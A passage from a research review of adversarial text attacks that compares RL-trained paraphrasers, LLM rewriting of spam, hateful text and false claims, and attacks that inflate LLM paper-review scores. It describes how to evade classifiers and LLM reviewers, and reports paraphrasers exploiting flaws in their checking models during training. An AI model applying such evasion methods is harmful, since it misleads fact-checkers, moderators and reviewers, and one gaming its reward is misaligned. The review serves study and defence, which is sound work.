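where V is the drop in the target model's confidence in the original label, and δ is 1 if the paraphrase passes all five checks and 0 if it fails any of them.

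- A model trained to recognise contradictions must give a probability below 0.2 that the paraphrase contradicts the original.
- The cosine similarity of the two sentence embeddings must be at least 0.8.
- A grammar classifier must give a probability of at least 0.5 that the paraphrase is acceptable.
- The lengths must be within 30 characters of each other.
- The paraphrase must not add a word such as "however" or "nonetheless" at the beginning or end.

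There is no cap on the number of changed words. A paraphrase gets the full reward of 10 once the target model's confidence falls by 29 percentage points, for example from 99% to 70%, even if the model's answer is still right. Training therefore gives little incentive to lower the confidence further.

The KL penalty has a weight of 0.4, but it stays small because the researchers divide the log probabilities by the number of tokens. Even if the trained model makes each token of a paraphrase 100 times as likely as the starting model did, the penalty is only about 1.8 (0.4 × log 100). Early in training, a reward of 10 easily outweighs that. Once most paraphrases of an original get the full reward, the baseline rises too, and the penalty matters more in choosing between them. The five checks are probably the main reason the label stays correct.

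The researchers tested the method on short film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes and on financial news sentences that are positive, negative or neutral for an investor. The paraphrase model wrote 48 candidates for each original, and the attack succeeded if at least one fooled the target model and passed every check. The table shows the better of two training settings for each way of choosing words.

| How the model chooses words | Film reviews, before → after training | Financial news, before → after training |
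|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 30.6% → 46.8% | 20.8% → 83.6% |
| Most probable sentences (beam search) | 14.5% → 85.5% | 11.3% → 88.1% |
| Beam search with some variety | 20.6% → 57.7% | 13.2% → 79.9% |
| Beam search with more variety | 24.5% → 66.0% | 21.4% → 77.4% |

Beam search went from the worst method to the best. Before training, the most probable paraphrases were plain ones that the target model usually classified correctly, but training made attacks the most probable. These figures are the best of three runs on separate validation data, and the runs differed a lot. The paper's text also gives lower figures for beam search, 61.9% and 82.0%, but its comparison with other attacks uses the higher ones.

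Under the same five checks, TextFooler succeeded on 67.7% of the film reviews and used an average of 52 queries to the target model. The strongest of the other attacks succeeded on 93.9% but needed 976 queries. The trained paraphraser used 48 queries per review, not counting training, when it queried the target model repeatedly about every training sentence. An average of 19.6 of its 48 candidates succeeded, so an attacker with many texts to alter would eventually make up for the training queries.

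Some of the published examples of successful attacks are good paraphrases. "Elsewhere, the tendency is towards more developed packaging than before" became "Elsewhere the trend is toward more developed packaging than before", and the classifier's output changed from neutral to positive. But three people judged successful attacks on 41 of the financial sentences and found that only 59% kept the original sentence's label. The figure was 50% for the strongest competing attack and 100% for the paraphraser before attack training.

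All of these sentences had passed the five checks, so the checks let through many label changes. Part of the reason may be that a sentence can change from negative to neutral without contradicting the original. The researchers also used small models for the checks to save time and memory, and the paraphraser had thousands of training steps in which it could learn to exploit those models' mistakes.

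The perfect score before training covers only the 18 of 41 originals on which the untrained model fooled the classifier, and these were probably easier. Multiplying success rate by label retention gives about 47% for the trained model with some variety in its beam search. The untrained model succeeded on at most 21% of the financial sentences. Training therefore produced more valid attacks but also many more invalid ones, and an attacker would need people to tell them apart. The sample is small, and all three judges were among the paper's authors, though they did not know which method had produced each sentence.

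### What the paraphraser did without some of the checks

The researchers did not remove the parts of the reward one at a time, so the separate contributions of the KL penalty and the checks are unknown. The closest evidence comes from early trials, in which they kept changing the reward to stop unwanted behaviour. They added the length check because the model wrote very short sentences, and the rule about "however" because the model used words like it to soften almost any review.

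One original sentence was about a film that, "however ambitious and well-intentioned, fails to hit the entertainment bull's-eye". During training, some of the model's paraphrases left out "fails to", which reverses the verdict, or stopped before the verdict. Others added a phone number, switched partly to French, or repeated "and" until they reached the maximum length. Several of these paraphrases would have been unlikely under the starting model. The paper does not say whether the KL penalty was already in place when the model produced them, so they do not prove that the penalty failed.

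The right checks also depend on the task. In a test on classifying questions by the kind of answer they need, the attack succeeded against a BERT classifier on 95.8% of questions. One successful attack changed "Where does one find Rider College?" to "How does one find Rider College?" The answer needed changed from a place to a method, so the correct label arguably changed too. The classifier was still wrong, because it labeled the new question as one about an abbreviation.

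### Rewarding sentences that imply each other

*Finding a Needle in the Adversarial Haystack* replaces the yes-or-no checks in the reward with a score for preserved meaning. Its method, TPRL, trains a paraphraser based on the language model FLAN-T5 with the reward

r = 0.5 (1 − P(original label|x′)) + 0.5 MI(x, x′)

and a KL penalty with a weight of 0.2. The first term measures how much the paraphrase confuses the classifier. The second, mutual implication, is the average of two probabilities from another model: that the original implies the paraphrase, and that the paraphrase implies the original. "I bought an iPad" and "I bought a laptop" get a high BERTScore, but neither implies the other.

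The equal weights create a problem similar to Wong's. A perfect paraphrase that does not confuse the classifier at all scores 0.5, and so does an unrelated sentence that confuses it completely. The KL penalty favours the paraphrase, because the starting model is far more likely to generate it. A good attack scores close to 1, so training should favour good attacks whenever the model can find them.

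Much of the protection came from filtering the training data. The researchers collected 560,550 paraphrase pairs and kept 96,073. They dropped pairs with a semantic similarity below 50%, pairs that shared more than half their words, and pairs whose shared words came in much the same order. The starting model therefore learned from pairs that had passed a meaning limit and a minimum amount of change, the reverse of an edit limit. The KL penalty then kept the attack close to a distribution that these explicit rules had shaped.

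TPRL also generates ten alternatives matched to the length of the original and uses a separate tool to choose the one that best combines fluency with faithfulness. Before adding sentences to a classifier's training data, the researchers removed those with a mutual-implication score below 50%. This filter is fairly lenient. Two sentences can score 50% if only one implies the other, so a paraphrase that leaves out half of the original could pass.

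The starting model, an untargeted paraphraser, did not reliably pass even this filter. On three of the five datasets, its sentences were unusable because their mutual implication was too low. Staying close to this model would not have ensured that the attack preserved meaning. The score in the reward probably helped the attack preserve meaning better than the starting model did.

TPRL's sentences were fairly natural. A grammar classifier accepted 86% to 87% of them, compared with 73% to 86% for the paraphraser without attack training and 50% to 58% for two older attacks. The perplexity results were less favourable. When the target was the larger version of RoBERTa, for example, TPRL's sentences had an average perplexity of 303, compared with 231 for the paraphraser without attack training. These averages cover different datasets, because the filter had excluded that paraphraser from three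 of them.

Three people judged 36 of TPRL's film-review sentences and found that 72% kept the sentiment of the original. The figures for the two older attacks were 51.5% and 32.2%, on slightly smaller samples. With 36 sentences, the margin of error is about 15 percentage points, so 72% is not clearly better than the 59% that people measured for the reward with five checks on a different task.

Some paraphrases kept the label but changed the meaning. In one film review, "proves that a fresh take is always possible" became "proves that you dont need to reinvent the wheel", which is nearly the opposite, though both are praise. This may not matter for testing a sentiment classifier, but it would matter for a claim that a reader might act on.

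TPRL was mainly meant to improve classifiers. After training on its sentences, classifiers were more accurate on ordinary test data in 19 of 23 combinations of model and dataset. The gains were usually small, such as from 90.9% to 91.2% for the smaller version of BERT on film reviews. The largest was from 89.5% to 92.3% for DeBERTa on hate speech. In the combinations that were also tested with training sentences from the untargeted paraphraser, TPRL's advantage over it was never more than 0.7 points, which could be due to chance.

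Accuracy on TPRL's own adversarial sentences rose by about eight points on average, for example from 34.8% to 42.3% for the smaller BERT. About a quarter of the film-review sentences had changed sentiment, so some of the answers counted as errors in these tests were probably correct.

### A search with the same ingredients

*R&R* (Xu, Cuesta-Infante and colleagues, 2021) combines a model of natural text with a score for meaning without using reinforcement learning. It leaves the language model unchanged during the attack and runs a separate search for each sentence. The search repeatedly masks a few neighbouring words and uses BERT to suggest replacements. It multiplies BERT's probability for each word by a weight that favours words close to the original meaning, so a word is likely to be chosen only if it scores well on both.

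A second score then penalises the whole sentence for higher perplexity than the original, for a USE similarity below 0.95, and for a correct answer from the target model. The program always accepts a change that improves the score and sometimes accepts one that lowers it. For example, if nothing else changes, reducing the similarity from 0.95 to 0.90 lowers the score by one point, and the program accepts such a change 37% of the time. This lets the search pass through unpromising sentences on the way to better ones. Every ten steps, the program undoes any edits that the target model's error does not depend on.

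On short film reviews, this attack fooled BERT 63.4% of the time while keeping similarity above 0.95, compared with 26.0% for TextFooler under the same threshold. Its average log perplexity was 5.36, close to the original reviews' 5.27 and below TextFooler's 5.92. The comparison favours the new attack because it optimised both similarity and perplexity. But it shows that most attacks can still succeed under a strict similarity threshold when the search accounts for meaning and fluency from the start.

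### Large language models that rewrite on request

A large language model can rewrite a text without any attack training, and the attacker can give it feedback after each failed attempt. The model's weights never change, so there is no KL penalty. Its general training and any checks the attacker adds keep the rewrite natural and faithful.

*From Insight to Exploit* uses GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, both released in 2024, to rewrite spam, hateful or toxic comments, and false political claims. It sets no limit on edits. Its only check on meaning is a similarity score from 1 to 10, which a language model assigns. The minimum score is 7 for GPT-4o and 6 for Llama, and the attack runs for at most eight rounds.

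The published success rates count a text only after a rewrite has passed the similarity check, so they don't measure the share of rewrites that the check rejected. Comparing two thresholds gives an indirect idea of that share.

| Text to rewrite | Success with GPT-4o, minimum 5 → 7 | Success with Llama, minimum 5 → 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Spam text messages | 48.5% → 51.5% | 62.9% → 40.6% |
| Hate speech | 94.6% → 96.8% | 98.9% → 96.6% |
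| Toxic comments | 73.0% → 69.0% | 88.0% → 80.0% |
| False political claims | 70.9% → 59.5% | 100% → 100% |

The stricter minimum usually made little difference, but it eliminated about a third of Llama's successes on spam. Small differences mean little here, because GPT-4o's success rate on toxic comments at a minimum of 7 is 75.0% in the paper's main results, six points higher than in this comparison.

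A language model can detect changes in meaning that embeddings miss. The researchers tested a pair of sentences, one calling a project "a complete success" and the other "a complete failure". BERTScore rated their similarity at 0.96 and USE at 0.82, but GPT-4o rated it 1 out of 10. On the attacks, however, the language model's scores were often too high. Llama's hate-speech rewrites averaged 7.7 out of 10 from the language model, but their USE similarity was only 0.10. Many of the spam messages from a simpler version of the attack were fragments of the originals, yet Llama still scored them as similar.

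The paper reports no ratings by independent readers, but the researchers inspected the output and found that many hateful and toxic texts had become less aggressive. One rewrite of an abusive tweet replaced the insult with "this person". Another rewrite changed a false claim that a congressman was responsible for a federal loan guarantee to say that he had supported it. The rewritten tweet may no longer be hateful, and the rewritten claim might be true. Success rates above 90% on hate speech may therefore largely measure how well language models can make a text harmless.

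### Four checks on a rewritten claim

*Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines* applies stricter checks to political claims rewritten to fool four fact-checking systems that look up evidence before deciding whether a claim is true. A rewrite must have a cosine similarity of at least 0.61 and a BERTScore of at least 0.77. GPT-4o must also find that the core assertion is unchanged, and a smaller model must find the text coherent.

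The paraphrase models also have no edit limit. The original claims averaged 103 characters, and the successful rewrites differed from them by an average of 70 to 86 character edits, depending on the target. A conventional edit limit would have rejected nearly all of these rewrites.

With at most ten attempts per claim, the attack succeeded on 20.0%, 30.4% and 40.3% of claims against the three modern systems. It succeeded on 97.0% against an older system, partly because "not enough information" counted as a wrong answer. Four word- and character-level attacks succeeded on at most 3.9% against the modern systems under the same checks, though they had to be tuned on a substitute model. As with *From Insight to Exploit*, these rates count only rewrites that passed the checks, so they don't show how many each check rejected.

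People helped set the two similarity thresholds by judging 200 pairs of original and rewritten claims. They agreed perfectly on coherence but only moderately on whether two claims meant the same, with a score of 0.61 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They did not judge the attack's actual output, a step the paper leaves to future work.

That is a serious gap, because the successful rewrites often added words such as "might", "reportedly" and "potentially". For example, if the claim "The senator cut the budget" is false, "The senator reportedly cut the budget" is still true if a newspaper wrongly reported the cut. The paper treats such changes as a matter of style, but in fact-checking they can change the correct label. GPT-4o's check on the core assertion may have caught the worst cases, but GPT-4o also wrote the rewrites, so it may have missed its own errors.

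In one defence, GPT-4o simplified each claim and removed ambiguous qualifiers before the fact-checking system processed it, which cut the attack's success rate by 40% to 65%. This is some indirect evidence that the qualifiers contributed to the attack's success, although the defence also shortened and simplified the sentences.

### Whether any system manages without checks

None of these systems shows high validity without any explicit checks. The two trained paraphrasers had a KL penalty and explicit checks, and people found that 59% and 72% of their sentences kept the label. The 100% for the untrained paraphraser also comes from sentences that had passed five checks. That result is evidence that a paraphraser can be reliable when it isn't rewarded for fooling a classifier, but it doesn't show that a paraphraser stays reliable under that reward.

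Removing the checks does not guarantee more successful attacks either. For comparison, *From Insight to Exploit* ran PromptAttack, an older attack, without its usual limits on edits and similarity. The attack fooled GPT-4o and Llama on at most 1.2% of the texts in any dataset. Nobody rated the validity of its output.

A direct test would be to train the same paraphraser with several values of β and no other check, then have people label the sentences that fool the target model. This would show whether some value of β produces useful attacks while the labels stay correct, as β = 0.2 does in the example with three paraphrases. Both papers on trained paraphrasers kept β fixed, so neither ran this test.

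The case for dropping a naturalness limit is much stronger. In the fact-checking study, the successful rewrites had an average perplexity of 73 to 111, depending on the target, compared with 207 for the original claims. A cap that accepted the typical original would therefore accept most of the rewrites. In *From Insight to Exploit*, a perplexity filter that wrongly flagged at most 1% of ordinary texts missed 91% to 100% of the main attack's successful rewrites. A large language model already writes text that passes such a filter, even when it changes the original's meaning.

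## Which limits each use of adversarial text requires

Whether a fluent rewrite that changes the original's meaning is useful depends on its purpose. Adversarial text has several uses, which require different limits: attacking real systems, evaluating models, explaining their behaviour and adding to their training data. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) complain in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?* that most research mixes these uses.

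### Texts that people will read

Some adversarial texts have to fool a program and then a person. A phishing email, for example, must get past a filter and still look genuine to whoever opens it. *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) requires every attack to make changes that people don't easily notice. Researchers usually limit the edits and the change in meaning instead, to avoid the cost of asking people what they notice.

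In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023), Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy tested how well these substitutes work. They ran nine word-replacement attacks on classifiers of film and business reviews, keeping the limits that each attack's inventors had chosen. Then 378 adults judged the resulting texts, which were at most 50 words long.

Each participant first saw five altered and five unaltered reviews in random order. For each review, they decided whether it was positive or negative, judged its grammar and clarity, and said whether a person had written it or a computer had altered it. Anyone who suspected a computer marked the words that seemed changed. Participants then got four more altered reviews, learned how many words had changed in each, and tried to identify the changed words. Finally, they compared these four reviews with the originals.

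| Reviews | Substitutes come from a language model | Readers chose the correct label | Readers suspected a computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | – | 88.8% | 21.4% |
| IGA | no | 87.5% | 59.1% |
| Kuleshov | no | 86.8% | 63.9% |
| TextFooler | no | 85.9% | 61.5% |
| FGA (a faster GeneticAttack) | no | 84.2% | 46.5% |
| PWWS | no | 74.8% | 65.5% |
| BERT-Attack | yes | 71.1% | 63.9% |
| PSO | no | 63.5% | 68.5% |
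| BAE | yes | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| CLARE | yes | 55.4% | 55.9% |
| All nine attacks | – | 71.9% | 60.3% |

Readers of the reviews altered by BAE and CLARE did little better than chance at identifying the correct label, yet only one other attack raised less suspicion. Both attacks fill gaps in the text with a language model's suggestions, which tend to fit the context whether or not they preserve the sentiment. If an attacker needs readers to identify the correct label without becoming suspicious, at most 40% of the altered reviews would meet both requirements, or about 29% if the two outcomes were independent.

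Changing more words made readers more suspicious and the reviews less clear, but had no measurable effect on how often readers chose the correct label. Limiting edits therefore does more to conceal an attack than to protect the label. Readers suspected a computer in 86.8% of the altered reviews they found least clear and in 25.5% of those they found clearest. The second figure is close to that for unaltered reviews.

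The finding on grammar is less secure. Dyrmishi and colleagues report that readers suspected a computer in 44.6% of the reviews with grammatical errors and 73.0% of those without. They also report that readers saw fewer errors as more words changed, while the grammar checker LanguageTool found more. Both results would make sense if the researchers had reversed the answers when coding them. The questionnaire asked whether the text respects the rules of grammar, so "yes" means that the reader saw no errors. If the answers were reversed, bad grammar did raise suspicion.

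The participants also knew they were looking for altered text, and half of the text they saw at first was altered. People who open an email usually have no such warning, so 60% is probably too high for many real attacks.

Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025) used a stricter test in *Some Odd Adversarial Perturbations and the Notion of Adversarial Closeness*. They paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to compare original texts with TextFooler's versions. The workers saw each pair side by side with the changed words highlighted, and rated how close the two texts were from 1 ("very close") to 5 ("very different"). The average rating was 2.94 for 603 film reviews and 2.82 for 1,800 reviews of businesses on the website Trustpilot. About a third of the film reviews got a 4 or a 5.

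Because of the highlighting, these ratings can't show how often a reader would notice the changes, and the workers did not label the texts. An attacker's victims also rarely see the original. In the team's earlier study, readers saw TextFooler's film reviews without the originals and gave about 69% of them one of the two lowest ratings for suspicion and 21% one of the two highest. Readers in the 2023 questionnaire suspected 61.5% of TextFooler's reviews, so the result depends heavily on how researchers ask.

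Tonni and colleagues then looked for changes that readers find especially odd. In a review about cables from "the us and china", TextFooler had replaced "china" with "porcelain". In another, "bill" became "lois", the French word for laws. Pairs with a changed name were rated worse on average, at 3.12, while foreign words and wrong word forms made no clear difference.

The researchers banned all three kinds of change and made new versions of the 449 Trustpilot reviews that workers had rated 4 or 5. The new versions got better ratings in 247 cases. This is weak evidence for the bans, because the researchers had selected these reviews for their bad ratings. Most of those ratings came from a single worker, and workers often disagreed, so a second worker might have rated the old versions better too.

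The Trustpilot classifier predicted whether a review's writer was a man or a woman. Editing the review can't change the writer's gender, so the correct label stays the same. A writer who wants to stay anonymous could edit a review to fool the classifier, and would mainly care that the review still made the same point.

### Attackers with nothing to hide

Many attackers don't mind if people notice their changes. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service that someone could attack only with changes people can't detect, and found no compelling example. Subtlety can help an attacker, for instance by delaying discovery, but an attacker who can't make a subtle change can make a larger one or start from a different input.

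Gilmer and colleagues give the example of a person who illegally streams a boxing match and has to evade a program that recognises copyrighted video. The person can crop the picture or add a wide border. Viewers will notice, but they will put up with it because they want to see the match. Gilmer and colleagues also point out that knocking over a stop sign works every time and is easier than the attack researchers often imagine, in which someone alters the sign very slightly so that a self-driving car misreads it.

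Spammers have even more freedom because they write the whole message and don't have to start from an original, but the message still has to serve its purpose. Suppose a spammer wants to send "Click here for cheap watches". Changing it to "W4TCHES!!! ch3ap ch3ap cl1ck h3re" would break most edit and naturalness limits and might fail a similarity test, but the message would still sell watches. "Don't click here for cheap watches" adds one word and reads naturally, but it defeats the spammer's purpose.

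This spammer would also have no use for a fluent advertisement for somebody else's watches, although its correct label is still "spam". A generator with a perfect model of the class distribution p(x|y) would therefore not be enough for the spammer, though it would be enough for an attacker who can use any message of the right class, such as the one Ren and colleagues imagined flooding a monitoring system with reviews. Gilmer and colleagues note that spam researchers had already distinguished between getting any message through a filter and getting a particular one through.

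Chen and colleagues recommend that security research test its methods on security tasks and start from the goals of real attackers. Film reviews, the usual test material, fit this advice badly because it is hard to see what most attackers would gain from making a program misread one.

The main objection is that results without fixed limits are hard to compare. Morris and colleagues complained that attacks had no shared definition of success, and their experiments showed how much the limits affect the success rate. "The message still serves its purpose" is a vaguer requirement than "at most two words changed", so two teams could easily disagree about whether a message meets it.

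Gilmer and colleagues give reasons to doubt how much shared limits achieve. Nearly all the papers they surveyed on defending image classifiers used the same kind of limit on pixel changes, yet later tests showed that 18 proposed defences were weaker than their inventors had reported. A shared limit makes two results comparable, but both may be wrong, and neither may be a good measure of how a defence would perform against an attack that anybody would carry out.

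Researchers can also hold other parts of a test constant. They could give every attack the same 500 spam messages and 100 queries per message, then ask people whether they still understand the offer in the altered messages. This takes more work than counting words, but the results would be comparable across attacks.

The Alignment Forum post *unsolved research problems vs real world threat models* suggests a different defence of strict limits. Researchers can study small changes because nobody knows how to make models withstand them, even if real attackers would do something else. The post also notes that many papers don't really explain why they study imperceptible changes.

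### Texts for training a classifier

The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019) accepts invalid words and obvious grammatical errors only when the purpose is to make a model more robust. Such examples are easy to produce. In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022), Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues tested whether training on them protects a classifier against more natural attacks.

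The study used DeepWordBug's misspellings as the unrealistic attack and TextFooler's synonyms as the realistic one. LanguageTool's spelling corrections eliminated 87.4% of DeepWordBug's successful examples but only 7.3% of TextFooler's. DeepWordBug took 0.15 seconds per example and TextFooler took 0.7.

The researchers trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on ordinary text for one pass through the data and on adversarial examples for four more. They then attacked it with TextFooler and with PWWS, another synonym attack. The table shows the share of correct answers.

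| Dataset | Trained on examples from | Ordinary text | Under TextFooler | Under PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | no attack | 83.7% | 5.5% | 12.2% |
| | DeepWordBug | 83.4% | 9.3% | 19.6% |
| | TextFooler | 80.5% | 17.7% | 27.5% |
| Offensive tweets | no attack | 81.0% | 11.6% | 18.5% |
| | DeepWordBug | 77.1% | 19.2% | 28.0% |
| | TextFooler | 78.5% | 43.2% | 45.0% |
| News topics | no attack | 89.6% | 16.1% | 32.4% |
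| | DeepWordBug | 89.8% | 17.3% | 39.9% |
| | TextFooler | 89.9% | 26.1% | 45.7% |

Training on misspelled examples protected against synonym attacks, but the improvement was only 12% to 56% of that from training on TextFooler's examples. The largest gap was 24 percentage points, for tweets attacked with TextFooler. The paper's summary gives the gap as up to 16.94 points, which is the largest under PWWS attacks. Training on four times as many misspelled examples did not help further.

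To explain the difference, Dyrmishi and colleagues compared the examples' embeddings. Both attacks moved the texts in similar directions, but TextFooler's examples were spread over a larger region. Training on misspellings may therefore have prepared the classifier for only some of the changes that synonyms can cause.

The experiment doesn't show that realism caused the difference. TextFooler and both test attacks replace whole words, while DeepWordBug changes letters, so TextFooler's examples may have helped because they resembled the test attacks. A fairer comparison would use the same kind of edit under strict and loose limits. Morris and colleagues ran a similar comparison, training BERT on examples from TextFooler and from the stricter TFAdjusted. Neither set made the model significantly more robust.

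Tests outside language also suggest that training examples don't have to be realistic. The same researchers trained a program to recognise traffic from botnets (networks of hijacked computers). None of the unrealistic examples obeyed the known rules of network traffic, but the program trained on them withstood every realistic attack in the test. For malware, unrealistic examples helped little or not at all. The researchers attribute the difference to whether the unrealistic examples changed the input in the same direction as the realistic ones, and by a similar amount.

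Training examples do need correct labels, which researchers usually copy from the original texts. If an edit has changed the correct label, the classifier learns a mistake, as CLIP apparently did when it learned to treat words like "bear" and "beer" alike. In the 2023 questionnaire, readers gave the wrong label to 14% of TextFooler's reviews and 25% of PWWS's, compared with 11% of unaltered ones. The hardening experiment therefore probably used some wrong labels in training and counted some wrong answers as correct in its tests. A generator that writes texts of a requested class can supply labels without originals, but some of those labels are also wrong.

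How long the protection lasts depends on the attacker. Gilmer and colleagues point out that an attack that ignores the defender's model produces inputs from a fixed distribution, so the defender can collect samples and learn from them. If the attacker adapts to each new version of the model, there is no fixed distribution to learn.

### Texts for testing a deployed model

*Breaking the Reviewer* tests language models as reviewers of scientific papers, a task where an attacker would have an obvious motive. Four models gave each of 523 papers eight scores, usually from 1 to 10, for qualities such as originality and clarity. The attacks altered the papers to raise the total score, and counted as successful if it rose by at least one point.

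The correct label is the score the paper deserves. A model that raises the score when the research hasn't changed has made a mistake, so the constraints had to keep the paper's content fixed. The researchers changed only passages whose wording also appeared in the model's review of the original, mainly to keep the search short. For most attacks they considered only the 50 most important words, and for the two word-replacement attacks they allowed at most 15 substitutes. They otherwise largely followed the settings of an earlier benchmark, and measured similarity afterwards.

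They also asked 31 master's and PhD students to look for the changes. In one task, the students saw an altered and an unaltered paper and tried to tell which was which. In the other, they knew a paper had been altered and looked for the altered paragraph.

| Attack | What it changes | Success across the four models | Students identified the altered paper | Students found the paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
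| DeepWordBug | letters | 81–91% | 62% | 96% |
| PuncAttack | punctuation | 77–87% | 88% | 69% |
| TextFooler | words | 85–92% | 63% | 26% |
| BERT-Attack | words | 71–90% | 50% | 8% |
| StyleAdv | the style of whole sentences | 82–92% | 73% | 21% |

BERT-Attack was the hardest to detect, but in the paper's example it changed "implicit relation discovery" to "explicit relation discovery". This changes the scientific claim, so a different score might be justified. The sentences BERT-Attack changed still had an average BERTScore of 0.98. DeepWordBug's misspellings were easy to detect but didn't change the claims, so they suit this test better. Being hard to detect matters only if an author would also have to hide the changes from human readers.

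StyleAdv rewrote sentences in the style of the Bible, which would break any ordinary edit limit. When GPT-4o-mini reviewed papers rewritten this way, its scores for substance were more sensitive to the rewriting than its scores for clarity. A new style could reasonably change a paper's clarity score, but biblical phrasing adds nothing to its substance, so the sensitivity of the substance scores is better evidence of an error than the rise in the total score.

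The success rates are harder to interpret. One point is a small change in a total that can reach 80, and the average rise was between 2.4 and 4.7 points. The attacks used an average of 25 to 69 queries per paper to search for the version with the highest score. The models' answers also varied at random, so some totals might have risen even if the edits had no effect. Having the models score each unaltered paper as many times and keeping the highest total would show how much of the rise was due to chance.

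To measure how often a deployed model makes mistakes in ordinary use, a developer needs test texts that resemble what its users write. A naturalness limit helps with this but would hinder a search for the worst mistakes an attacker could cause. The table compares these two purposes with certification.

| Purpose | Edit limit | Meaning limit | Naturalness limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling a program and human readers | useful: fewer changes raise less suspicion | required: the message must survive | required: readers must not suspect tampering |
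| Fooling a program without disguise | beside the point | required, but only for what the message has to achieve | beside the point, unless the program rejects odd text |
| Comparing attacks | useful: easy to state exactly | required: a changed label is not a success | useful if the comparison is about natural text |
| Certifying a classifier's answers | required: it defines what the proof covers | useful for choosing the permitted substitutes | beside the point |
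| Training a more robust classifier | useful for keeping copied labels correct | required if the labels are copied | useful if the expected attacks are fluent |
| Testing a deployed model | useful for keeping most of the content fixed | required: the right answer must stay known | useful for measuring errors in ordinary use |
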